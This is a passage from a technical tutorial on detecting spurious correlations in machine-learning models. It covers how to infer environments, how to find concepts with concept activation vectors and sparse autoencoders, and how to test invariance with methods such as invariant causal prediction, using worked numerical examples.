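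Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the same feature is the better predictor in every environment. They find this realistic for molecules and write that it also resolves the example from Lin and colleagues. The assumption alone cannot resolve that example, because colour is the better predictor in both environments of process A and in both environments of process B, so the assumption holds for both processes and does not distinguish them. One still has to know whether the better predictor is the shortcut. To determine this, Chen and colleagues use an assistant model that has to be sensitive to changes of environment, and EIIL relies on much the same assumption.

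### Adding outside information

The way out that Lin and colleagues propose, called ZIN, is to use a further variable Z that comes with each example, such as the time, the location or other metadata. Like EIIL, ZIN searches for the split that most violates invariance, but it may assign examples to environments only on the basis of Z. Under some further assumptions, they prove that it finds the invariant features if two conditions hold, and that it fails if either does not:

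- *Invariance is preserved.* Given the invariant features, no way of dividing up Z provides any more information about the label.
- *Spurious features are exposed.* For every spurious feature, some way of dividing up Z changes its relation to the label.

Assigning examples to environments by coin toss preserves invariance but does not expose spurious concepts. Splitting by the album or the reviewer's flag fails to preserve invariance, as does any scheme that can assign each example to an environment separately. Lin and colleagues give EIIL as an example of such a scheme.

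They also warn against using a direct cause of the label as Z. Peters and colleagues permit this, but in their method the cause can be one of the candidate variables. If it is missing from the features, the label will depend on the environment even given all the features. This may have affected an experiment on recognising land cover from satellite data, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy when Z was location and 62.5% when Z was climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate to climate itself carrying information about the land cover.

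A good Z can help a lot. In one task, models trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 had to predict the prices of houses built later, relative to others built in the same year. With the year of construction as Z, ZIN's mean squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ERM, 0.96 for EIIL, and 0.45 for IRM with hand-made ten-year bands as environments. In another task, the model had to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. Accuracy in the worst test environment rose from 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute to 67.3% with seven, which included "young" and "eyeglasses" but not gender.

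### Other inference methods

Most other methods assume, like EIIL, that a model learns the shortcut first and so misclassifies the examples that contradict it. They differ mainly in how they keep the model from learning anything else. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) objects that earlier methods had to stop training at exactly the right moment, and that they needed validation data with human-labeled groups to find that moment. Without those labels, EIIL's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background in Waterbirds falls from 78.7% to 64.5%.

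XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM is likely to change that example's label to the wrong answer, which pushes both networks towards the shortcut. After training, the examples that either network misclassifies form one environment and the rest form the other. On four standard benchmarks, classifiers trained on these environments did about as well on their worst groups as classifiers trained on human annotations. But Pezeshki and colleagues also ran XRM on digit data like those from processes A and B, and it reached 71% where shape was invariant and 57% where colour was. They add that checking whether a discovered split is valid requires knowing the invariant feature, which is what one is trying to find.

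The newer methods refine the bet. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, sort examples into "easy" and "hard" branches of a tree according to whether the model got them right, and work out how well this should separate the groups. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share ρ of examples, and the model departs from the shortcut in a share ε, then the proportion of the model's errors that contradict the shortcut is

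(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, which they consider typical of Waterbirds, about 72% of the examples in the "hard" branch contradict the shortcut, compared with 5% of all examples. If the model departs from the shortcut in a fifth of cases (ε = 0.2), the same formula gives only 17%, so most of the "hard" branch follows the shortcut.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the data without a separate reference model. Partway through training, it measures how much closer each example is to the average of its own class than to that of the strongest rival class, and splits the data at the median. Its reported worst-group accuracy averages 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method using the same information, which still includes validation data with group labels.

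Some methods group examples by similarity instead of by a model's mistakes. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) applies k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the features that its model treats as environmental, and Discover and Cure also uses clusters. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025), which covers physical systems, reverses EIIL's search and picks the assignment of examples to environments with the lowest loss, without being given the number of environments.

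### Choosing a split and recognising a bad one

In practice, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. List everything on record about where each example came from, such as the place, date, device, collector and source file.
2. Strike out whatever the label could have influenced, including the ways in which people selected or sorted the examples.
3. Strike out any division across which the labelling standard changed, and any direct cause of the label that is not among the concepts.
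4. Among what remains, prefer divisions across which the suspected shortcuts are likely to vary, and do not merge environments that have enough examples to stand alone.
5. Fix the division before testing any concept.
6. If nothing remains, infer a split, but treat the concepts it exposes as leads about the reference model, to follow up with new data from a known source.

If nearly every concept is unstable, including ones that clearly belong to the label, then most likely either the split depends on the label or annotators applied different standards. A large difference in label frequencies between environments also suggests one of these problems, though it can have a harmless cause. An inferred split is worth checking by repeating the inference with a different reference model, such as one trained for less time. If the list of suspected spurious concepts changes, the list reflects the models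 more than the data.

If no concept is unstable, the split may be little better than a random one. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a check for this based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. At least one input feature should share 0.05 nats (about 0.07 bits) or more with the environment. The weakest split in the paper scored 0.396. The paper also compares the environment's mutual information with the true label to its mutual information with an ordinary model's predictions, and takes a gap near zero as a sign that the inputs account for any link between environment and label. The reviewer's flag, the worst split in the table, would pass that comparison. The flagged and unflagged photographs contain equal shares of cows and of cow-shaped bodies, so both quantities are zero for a model that goes by shape.

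## Choosing concepts and finding them in a model

Once the environments are fixed, an analyst needs a list of candidate concepts and a record of which examples contain each one. The analyst can't identify a concept as spurious if it isn't on the list, however much its predictive power varies between environments. People can annotate the data or define concepts with example images, or an algorithm can extract candidates from a trained model.

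### Annotations and example images

Annotation is the most direct method. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes covering the colour, shape and pattern of the birds' parts. With labels like these, researchers can compare the concepts' predictive power across environments without looking inside a model. Labelling every concept takes enormous human effort, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025), although some newer methods leave part of the work to language models.

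Defining a concept by a small set of example images takes less work. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) did this with as few as 30 images from a search engine. The examples don't have to come from the training data, so analysts can build a reusable bank of these sets, such as the one in Discover and Cure, which covers 224 concepts.

In *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues tested how good the examples need to be. They generated 50 pictures of land and 50 of water with an image generator, and used them to label the backgrounds in the Waterbirds benchmark. On average, 76% of the group labels they assigned were right, and they found 84% of each group's true members. A classifier trained with these labels reached 88.8% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, compared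 with 62.6% for ERM.

They got this result by asking for pictures of bamboo, broadleaf trees, oceans and lakes, which they knew to be the backgrounds in Waterbirds. When they asked only for "a land background" or "a water background", accuracy on the worst group fell to 53.1%, below that of ERM. The number of pictures mattered less. Two well-matched pictures of each kind were enough to beat a clustering method that scored 76.2%.

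### Concept activation vectors

To get from example images to a detector, Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV). A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. If a layer has m activations, each image corresponds to a point in an m-dimensional space. A CAV is a direction in that space that separates images with the concept from images without it. The procedure is as follows:

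1. Collect positive images, which show the concept, and negative images, which are often just random ones.
2. Run all of them through the trained model and record the activations f(x) at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, which finds weights v and an offset b such that v·f(x) + b is above zero for the positive images and below zero for the negative ones, as far as possible.
4. Take the vector v. It is perpendicular to the flat boundary where v·f(x) + b = 0 and points towards the positive side. Scaled to length 1, it is the CAV.

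To compare environments, the analyst can then compute v·f(x) + b for every training image and count the concept as present if the result is positive.

A simpler way to get v is to subtract the average activations of the negative images from those of the positive ones. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend this method for a stable direction. They cite a finding that it is about 46 times as fast as logistic regression, a standard way to fit the classifier.

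### Concepts found without supervision

Annotations and example sets cover only the concepts that somebody thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for others in the activations themselves. It is a second, smaller network with an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(E(a − b))

â = Dz + b

Here a is the list of activations, E and D are matrices, and b is an offset. The encoder turns a into a list z, usually a longer one, in which the function σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder approximately reconstructs a from the remaining entries. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping z sparse. Each entry of z, called a unit, is a candidate concept, and the corresponding column of D is its direction. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this method is used because networks are thought to represent more features than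 they have neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

The units have no names, so somebody has to look at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and work out what they have in common. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes doing this for Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects in images, using the top 64 examples for each unit. One unit responded strongly to hands, which the paper describes as a spurious concept.

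Units often don't match nameable concepts. Klotz and colleagues list three known problems: one concept can be split across several units, a general unit can miss cases that more specialised units detect, and concepts that occur together can merge into one unit. They searched for the units that best matched human annotations of birds and everyday scenes. Even combinations of up to three units per attribute matched the annotations much less closely than linear classifiers trained on the same activations with those annotations.

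They also edited photographs to change exactly one attribute, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matched units responded. For one type of SAE trained on the bird images, adding units improved the match with the annotations but eventually made the response to edits much worse. Some units probably matched an attribute only because they tracked something that accompanied it. Scores that don't use annotations are no substitute, because Chiaburu and colleagues found that the established scores of this kind correlated neither with one another nor with a test of how well a language model could predict a unit's activations from a verbal description of the unit.

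Object-centric learning divides each image into parts, ideally one per object, and gives each part its own vector. Parts that recur across images are candidate concepts. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) applies concept discovery to shortcuts. Object-centric learning seems less suited to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or compression.

### Present, decodable and used

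Finding a detector for a concept does not show that the model relies on it. A concept is *present* in the data if some examples contain it. It is *decodable* from a model if a detector can identify those examples from the model's activations. The model *uses* it if changing how the model represents the concept would change the model's predictions. The comparison across environments measures the predictive power of a concept's presence, and decodability is only a means of detecting that presence. Calling an unstable concept a shortcut also requires evidence that the model uses it.

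Kim and colleagues measure use by nudging an image's activations in the direction of the CAV and seeing how the model's score for a class changes:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x))·v

Here h is the function that turns activations into the score for that class, and ∇h is its gradient. If v stands for stripes and the class is "zebra", a positive S(x) means that slightly more stripiness would raise the model's zebra score for x. The TCAV (Testing with CAVs) score is the share of the class's images with a positive S(x). A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent effect.

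This measure is only as good as the direction v. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of two language models and found that most units were sensitive to only one concept. But increasing the activation of the best unit for one concept often also changed unrelated concepts in the model's final layer. A unit that detects a concept cleanly may therefore be a poor tool for testing whether the model uses that concept.

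### Detectors that track something else

Most studies judge a CAV by how accurately its classifier recognises the concept in new images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes* that this measure can be misleading. They worked with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each kind, they trained a linear classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without.

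They then collected images without horses that the horse detector had wrongly flagged, and trained a second detector to separate them from other images without horses. Because none of its training images contained a horse, the second detector could have learned only what tends to accompany horses, such as pasture. Averaged over all 148 objects, these second detectors still recognised the intended object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two detectors' directions for each object were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). For comparison, the similarity between "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44.

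In a further test, they replaced the background of each test image with a random one. The ordinary detectors' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Reliance on the background must explain much of this drop, because detectors trained to respond at the object's location fell only from 63% to 59%. The artificial look of the edited images may explain part of it. The detectors trained on location were poor at recognising objects in ordinary images, though. Making a detector ignore position helped with both problems.

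Mueller and colleagues measured how strongly two concepts can be correlated before detectors confuse them. They generated 382,459 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied the correlation between pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. They still outperformed the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) up to a correlation of about 0.9, so Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods when one knows which concepts to look for. One kind of SAE, trained on differences between pairs of sentences, did not get noticeably worse even at the highest correlations.

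These were simple sentences with only four concepts, so the 0.5 threshold may not apply to photographs. But the correlations between grass and "cow" in the two countries, 0.6 and 0.8, are both above it, so a grass detector trained on those photographs could easily end up partly detecting cows.

### How a bad detector creates instability

A detector's mistakes carry over into the comparison between environments. Suppose a concept agrees with the label in a share p of images, and the detector is right about the concept in a share r of images, regardless of whether the concept agrees with the label. The detector's output then agrees with the label in a share

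q = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

The second term is there because a wrong reading of a concept that disagrees with the label happens to match the label.

The table applies this to body shape in the two countries. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of each country's images, so any difference in the last two columns comes from the detector.

| Detector for body shape | Accuracy, first country | Accuracy, second country | Agreement with label, first country | Agreement with label, second country |
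|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Works badly in the second country | 95% | 70% | 72.5% | 60% |
| Goes by grass in a random 40% of images | 86% | 88% | 77% | 81% |

The second detector makes a perfectly stable concept seem to move by 12.5 points, which is more than grass really moves (ten points). This could happen if the photographs from the second country were darker than those used to train the detector.

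The third detector makes the kind of mistake that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found. Its predictive power shows some of the same instability as that of grass, although its accuracy is almost the same in both countries. The mistake is visible in a comparison of two groups of images: the detector is always right when grass and shape point to the same animal, but only 60% right when they point to different ones.

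Detector errors can also hide instability. If a grass detector is perfect in the first country and 87.5% accurate in the second, grass will appear to agree with the label 80% of the time in both.

### Concept circuits

Some candidates come from the way concepts are connected inside a model. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, map these connections in vision transformers, a common type of image model. They use a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce part of the model's computation across layers instead of the activations at one layer. Its weights are the same for every image, so one can read from them how strongly a concept s in one layer feeds a concept t in a later one:

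w(s → t) = (Σ dₛ,ₗ)·eₜ

Here dₛ,ₗ is what s contributes to layer l, eₜ is the pattern that activates t, and the sum runs over the layers between s and t. The resulting map is a concept circuit.

Chen, Li and Peng look for shortcuts by first finding the concept with the most influence on a class. They then compare every other concept's weight towards that class concept with how often the two are active together in images of the class. They flag a concept as spurious if the weight is high but the two are rarely active together. In a model trained on ImageNet, this method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier researchers had found by other means.

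The method needs no environments because it detects a mismatch between how much the model relies on a concept and how often the concept occurs with the class. It can therefore miss a shortcut that usually occurs with the class. Grass appears in 85% of the cow photographs, so a model that relied on it would show both a high weight and frequent joint activity, a combination Chen, Li and Peng classify as "causal". They combine images from three collections to reduce bias, but that helps only if cows stand on grass less often in the other collections.

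There is some evidence that the circuits reflect what the models do. In tests on 50 ImageNet classes, neutralising the ten most important concepts in each class's circuit cut the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, from 60% to 22%, while neutralising random concepts did not reduce it. Importance was calculated by multiplying each weight by how often the two concepts were active together, because interference can produce high raw weights between largely unrelated concepts. When the concepts were chosen by raw weight instead, neutralising them lowered accuracy only to 48%. A high weight combined with rare joint activity can therefore indicate interference as well as a shortcut, and a person still has to inspect the images to say what each concept is.

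They also built circuits for individual images and used them to neutralise concepts that appeared with only one type of background in Waterbirds. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% for waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 95% for landbirds on land. This suggests that the circuits captured the background, at least in a dataset where the analyst already knew what to look for.

### Checks before testing

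The most important check is the detector's accuracy in each environment. This means labelling some images from each by hand, including images of every class with and without the concept. If accuracy is near 80%, 200 images give an estimate that is good to within about six percentage points. It is also worth measuring accuracy separately for images with and without whatever usually accompanies the concept, which would expose the third detector in the table. If accuracy differs between environments but the errors are unrelated to the label, the analyst can solve the earlier formula for the true agreement:

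p = (q + r − 1)/(2r − 1)

Otherwise, improving the detector or using hand labels is safer. Another quick test is to cover up the concept in a few images and see whether the detector still reports it. Sinha and Zhang describe a study in which models kept reporting certain concepts after researchers had masked the parts of the images that showed those concepts.

Refitting the detector with different negative images shows how much a result depends on them. Even a random set of images yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues typically refit 500 times and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores are consistent. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random negatives, and confirmed this on images, text and tables.

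The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, however, because the score depends only on whether S(x) is positive, and S(x) keeps changing sign for images where it is near zero. Averaging the score over several fits solves this problem. Whether a concept counts as present also depends on a sign, so it makes sense to repeat the whole comparison between environments with each new fit. If the difference between environments is no larger than the spread between fits, it is not evidence of instability. The choice of layer also matters because *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers and can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

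Finally, the list should not contain near-duplicates. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular. Analysts can look for pairs with high cosine similarity, or pairs that the detectors nearly always find together, and then merge them or train one concept directly against the other. If "grass", "pasture" and "field" all stay on the list, one unstable background will look like three findings, and any correction for the number of tests will be stricter than necessary. Duplicates can also make invariant causal prediction (ICP) return an empty set, because ICP returns only the concepts that belong to every acceptable set. If either of two near-copies can complete an acceptable set, neither belongs to all of them.

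## Testing whether a concept's predictive power changes

Once every example has an environment, a label and a list of concepts, the analyst has to choose which statistic to compare between environments and then judge whether any difference is larger than chance would produce.

### Three readings of "predictive power"

The predictive power of a concept can mean at least three things:

- how often the concept occurs given the label, such as the share of cow photographs that contain grass;
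- how likely the label is given the concept, such as the share of grass photographs that show a cow;
- the concept's coefficient, which is its weight in a regression that predicts the label from several concepts at once.

In the example of the two countries, all three lead to the same verdict:

| Quantity | Grass, first country | Grass, second country | Shape, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept given "cow" | 80% | 90% | 75% |
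| "Cow" given concept | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Coefficient, with both concepts included | 2.77 | 4.39 | 2.20 |

The coefficients are for logistic regression, which adds up the concepts' contributions to the logarithm of the odds. In the first country, the odds of "cow" are 4 to 1 with grass and 1 to 4 without it. These odds differ by a factor of 16, whose natural logarithm is 2.77.

The readings agree here only because cows and camels are equally common. The two hospitals had different shares of tumour patients. The shadow was equally common among tumour patients at both hospitals, and its coefficient would also be the same (3.58), but the chance of a tumour given the shadow was 89% at one and 47% at the other.

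The invariance argument applies the second reading to the full set of direct causes, not to a single concept. One can check a set by comparing its regression coefficients across environments, provided the regression has the right form and one also compares the intercept and the noise. Anti-causal tasks, like the hospital task, need the first reading instead.

### Correlation ranges and a simple test

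The quickest check, which *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* recommends as a diagnostic, is to compute each concept's correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the smallest from the largest. Grass has correlations of 0.6 and 0.8, so its range is 0.2. The range for shape is 0.

With real samples, no range is exactly 0. A range cannot be negative, so chance can only push a stable concept's range up, and it pushes harder when there are more environments. If shape agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere, its expected range is about 0.03 with two environments of 1,000 images. With ten environments of 50 images it is about 0.38, nearly twice the true range for grass. In the paper's linear model, telling stable concepts from unstable ones takes a number of examples per environment proportional to

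log(d·|E|) / Δ²

where d is the number of concepts, |E| the number of environments and Δ the gap between the ranges of the two kinds of concept. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the data needed, while doubling the number of concepts adds little.

Correlation also depends on how much a concept varies, so it can change across environments even when the concept's relationship to Y is invariant. In the earlier example with a cause X₁, suppose the variance of X₁ rises from 10 to 20 while the noise in Y keeps a variance of 10. The coefficient is 1 in both environments, but the correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.82. The range of a concept's correlations across environments is therefore good enough for ranking candidates, but not for deciding whether a concept is spurious.

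For a verdict on one yes-or-no concept, the textbook method is to compare two proportions. If the concept agrees with the label in a share p₁ of n₁ images and a share p₂ of n₂ images, then

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If the true shares are equal, z falls outside ±1.96 5% of the time. For grass, shares of 80% and 90% with 1,000 images per environment give a z of about 6.3, far outside that range. With 50 images per environment, the same shares give a z of about 1.4, which is within the range.

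Agreement can stay the same even when a concept's predictive power changes. Suppose grass becomes more common behind both animals, rising from 80% to 90% of cows and from 20% to 30% of camels. Agreement stays at 80%, because the gain on cows cancels the loss on camels. But the chance of "cow" falls from 80% to 75% given grass, and from 20% to 12.5% without it. It is safer to compare environments separately on images with the concept and on images without it.

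### Screening hundreds of concepts

If all 224 concepts in the Discover and Cure bank were stable, a 5% threshold would still flag about 11 of them.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here 5% becomes 0.022%, and z has to exceed about 3.7 instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests at or below 5%. With about 340 images per environment, the typical z for grass equals the new threshold, so the test would miss the difference about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 510 images per environment.

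Bonferroni is strict, and an analyst who plans to inspect every flagged concept may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged concepts. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this for the units of a sparse autoencoder trained on a small language model. The method gives each unit a "knockoff", an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other units but no information of its own about the label. A regression then predicts the label from the originals and copies together, and a unit counts as a discovery if its coefficient is sufficiently larger than its copy's. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 of the 512 most active units passed when the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

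The guarantee holds only on average over repetitions, and it relies on the activations being close to normally distributed, which is doubtful for units that are usually zero. Enkhbayar also treats the other 75% of units as noise or spurious correlation, although a unit can be excluded just because its signal is weak. The method tests for association with the label, so it would need to be adapted to detect *changes* in association. A simpler option is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works on any list of p-values, including those from the comparison of proportions.

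### Two causes that look spurious

No correction for chance helps with the problem that the zebras' stripes illustrated, which is that a perfectly good cause can be unstable when tested alone. To put numbers on it, let

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

where all three terms have variance 1 and the noise is independent of the other two. The correlation r between X₁ and X₂ is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. The coefficient of X₁ on its own is

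Cov(X₁, Y)/Var(X₁) = 1 + r

which is 1.2 in the first environment and 1.8 in the second. The regression credits X₁ with part of the effect of X₂, and the size of that part depends on how closely the two go together. X₂ on its own has the same problem. With both in the regression, each has a coefficient of 1 in both environments.

| Set | Coefficients, first | Coefficients, second | Residual variance, first | Residual variance, second |
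|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 3.40 | 4.60 |
| {X₁} | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.96 | 1.36 |
| {X₂} | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.96 | 1.36 |
| {X₁, X₂} | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An analyst who tested one concept at a time would flag both causes, and more data would only make the mistake look more certain.

In linear regression this happens only if the causes are correlated, but in logistic regression it can happen even when they are independent. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam et al., 2023) warns that many common regression models are not "collapsible", meaning that they do not keep their form when one adds or drops a variable related to the label. Suppose the log-odds of the label are X₁ + 2X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent concepts that each take the value +1 or −1. If we leave X₂ out of the regression, the coefficient of X₁ is 1 in an environment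 where X₂ is always +1, and 0.45 in one where X₂ is +1 half the time. X₁ therefore looks unstable even though its effect is the same in both environments.

### The two regression tests of ICP

This is why invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests sets of variables. Peters and colleagues give two tests for linear regression. The first uses a result that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, and asks whether a regression fitted elsewhere predicts an environment as well as it should. For a set S, it works as follows:

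1. Leave out one environment e and fit the regression on all the others. Let σ̂² be the estimated variance of the errors there.
2. Predict the label for the nₑ examples in e, and put the prediction errors in a list D.
3. Compute F = DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (σ̂²nₑ). The matrix Σ allows for the fact that the fitted coefficients are themselves uncertain.
4. Compare F with the F distribution with nₑ and m − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of examples outside e.
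5. Repeat for every environment, and reject S if any p-value is below α divided by the number of environments.

In large samples, Σ has little effect, and F is roughly the mean squared error in e divided by the mean squared error in the other environments. For the set {X₁} from the table, leaving out the first environment gives a fitted coefficient of 1.8, and the errors in the first environment have variance 1.96 + 0.6² = 2.32. F is then about 2.32/1.36 = 1.71. When the second environment is left out, F is about 0.88, which is no evidence that the predictions have got worse. The test must leave out each environment in turn because the failure may show in only one direction. With 1,000 examples per environment, the threshold for F is about 1.13, so the test easily rejects {X₁}. With 50, the threshold is about 1.8, and the test will fail to reject {X₁} more often than not.

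This test assumes normally distributed errors and is slow on large samples, and Peters and colleagues say it is not straightforward to extend to classification. Their second test fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted labels) across environments. A t-test compares the mean residual in each environment with the mean in the others, and an F-test does the same for the variance. The analyst corrects both p-values for the number of environments, doubles the smaller one, and rejects S if the result is below α.

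For {X₁}, the pooled coefficient is 1.5. The residuals average zero in both environments, but their variances are 2.05 and 1.45, so the F-test rejects the set. The second test ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients but is much faster. On the yeast data, the first test took about ten times as long, even with a subsample of 1,000. Held-out knockouts confirmed six of the eight strongest effects that each test found. Three of the four rival methods got two right, and the fourth got one.

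The second test is faster but can miss a complete reversal, as an example in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) shows. Suppose the slope of Y on X is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other. The pooled regression line is flat, and the residuals have the same distribution in both environments, so the second test does not detect the change. Chow's test does, because a line fitted in one environment predicts very poorly in the other.

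### Yes-or-no labels

For classification, Peters and colleagues suggest a version of the second test that fits a logistic regression to the pooled data and checks whether the average residual is the same in every environment. This version would not detect that grass predicts "cow" differently in the two countries. The pooled model gives an 85% chance of "cow" on grass and 15% elsewhere. In the first country the true figures are 80% and 20%, so the average residual is −0.05 on grass and +0.05 off it. Half the images show grass, so the two cancel. In the second country the signs are reversed, so the average residual is zero in both countries, however many images there are.

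Comparing the residual variances as well would flag grass as spurious, but it would also flag stable concepts. Suppose that in every environment, the label has a 90% chance of being 1 when a concept is present and a 50% chance when it is absent. If 20% of images contain the concept in one environment and 80% in another, the residual variance is 0.218 in the first and 0.122 in the second, although the relation between concept and label is the same. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) compares whole residual distributions, and warns that its test may reject true hypotheses too often unless the noise is simply added to the prediction. Labels that can only be 0 or 1 don't meet this condition.

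*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes four tests for yes-or-no labels. The last column shows the result each test would give for the set containing only grass, with unlimited data.

| Test | What it compares | Result for grass |
|---|---|---|
| Residual mean | The average residual in each environment | 0 in both, so it misses the change |
| Residual covariance (TRAM-GCM) | Whether errors in predicting the label go together with errors in predicting the environment | Covariance of 0, so it misses the change |
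| Target prediction | How well a model ranks cows above camels when given the true environment or a shuffled one | 0.875 against 0.850 |
| Environment prediction | The loss in guessing the environment when given the true label or a shuffled one | 0.683 against 0.693 |

The last two succeed only if the model allows the effect of grass to differ between countries. A random forest can do this, but a plain logistic regression can't.

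TRAM-GCM, the test Kook and colleagues introduced, works when a change pushes the label's probability in one consistent direction. In their example, with 500 observations, X₁, a cause of the label, and X₂, an effect of it, both shift between two environments. The residuals are uncorrelated for {X₁} but not for {X₂} or {X₁, X₂}, even though {X₁, X₂} predicts best. The grass example is difficult for the test because the changes on and off grass are equal and opposite.

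Kook and colleagues also offer a more direct test for regressions of this kind. It adds the environment to the regression, both on its own and multiplied by each concept, and checks whether all the added coefficients are zero. For grass, these coefficients would be about −0.81 and 1.62, which the test would easily detect with 1,000 images per country.

If the set contains only a few yes-or-no concepts, the analyst can compare the share of cows between countries within each combination of concepts, without a model. With 1,000 images per country, this gives a z of 4.5 for the images on grass and −4.5 for the others. But ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, which leaves about one image per combination in each country.

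A blind spot does not invalidate ICP's guarantee, but it is the worse kind of error for someone looking for shortcuts, because they will mistake the shortcut for a stable concept.

### The cost of testing sets

With d concepts there are 2ᵈ sets to test, which is manageable for 13 concepts (8,192 sets). Peters and colleagues tested that many on data about 4,739 American school pupils to find out what influences whether a pupil earns a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived more or less than ten miles from a four-year college. The test accepted 1,565 sets. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had a clear effect across all of them.

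With 224 concepts, the number of possible sets has 68 digits. Allowing at most three concepts per set reduces this to about 1.9 million. An analyst can also shortlist the concepts that best predict the label in the pooled data. For each yeast gene, Peters and colleagues shortlisted ten others and tried sets of up to three, which leaves 176 sets. If the shortlist includes all the true causes with probability 1 − α, the guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. They also note that ICP can stop as soon as the empty set passes, though an analyst looking for unstable concepts should continue.

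A better search algorithm is unlikely to eliminate the need for long computation altogether. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, proved that even deciding whether a non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard, including with two environments, linear relations and no sampling error. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the number of concepts. This is a worst-case result, and many practical problems are easier. But fast methods can need more data than exhaustive search. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports that, on artificial problems built to contain many nearly invariant features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

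Gu and colleagues fit one regression to the pooled data but penalise each variable's coefficient according to how much including that variable can make predictions vary between environments. Without the penalty, this is ordinary regression. As the penalty grows, the result moves towards the invariant solution, and under extra assumptions it reaches that solution with a reasonable amount of computation.

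A very high or very low number of passing sets can be a sign of a problem. If nearly all sets pass, the environments may be too similar or the samples too small. If none pass, it is probably because a cause is missing from the list, the regression has the wrong form, or the labelling process differs between environments. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues made a prediction for a gene only if at least one set fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. When they lowered this threshold to 0.01, the number of checkable predictions rose from 8 to 21, but the number of correct ones rose only from 6 to 9.

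Because any single test can go wrong, Kühne and colleagues prefer to average the predictions of all sets that pass and also predict well. They tried this on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured lamp and several sensors. The three training environments differed in how the experimenters had interfered with two of the sensors. Only one set passed both filters, and it contained the lamp settings and the two untouched sensors but not the altered pair.

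### When the test finds no change

A concept's predictive power can change even when the test doesn't detect it. With 50 images per environment, grass gives a z of 1.4, and a report that only called this "not significant" would put grass in the same class as body shape.

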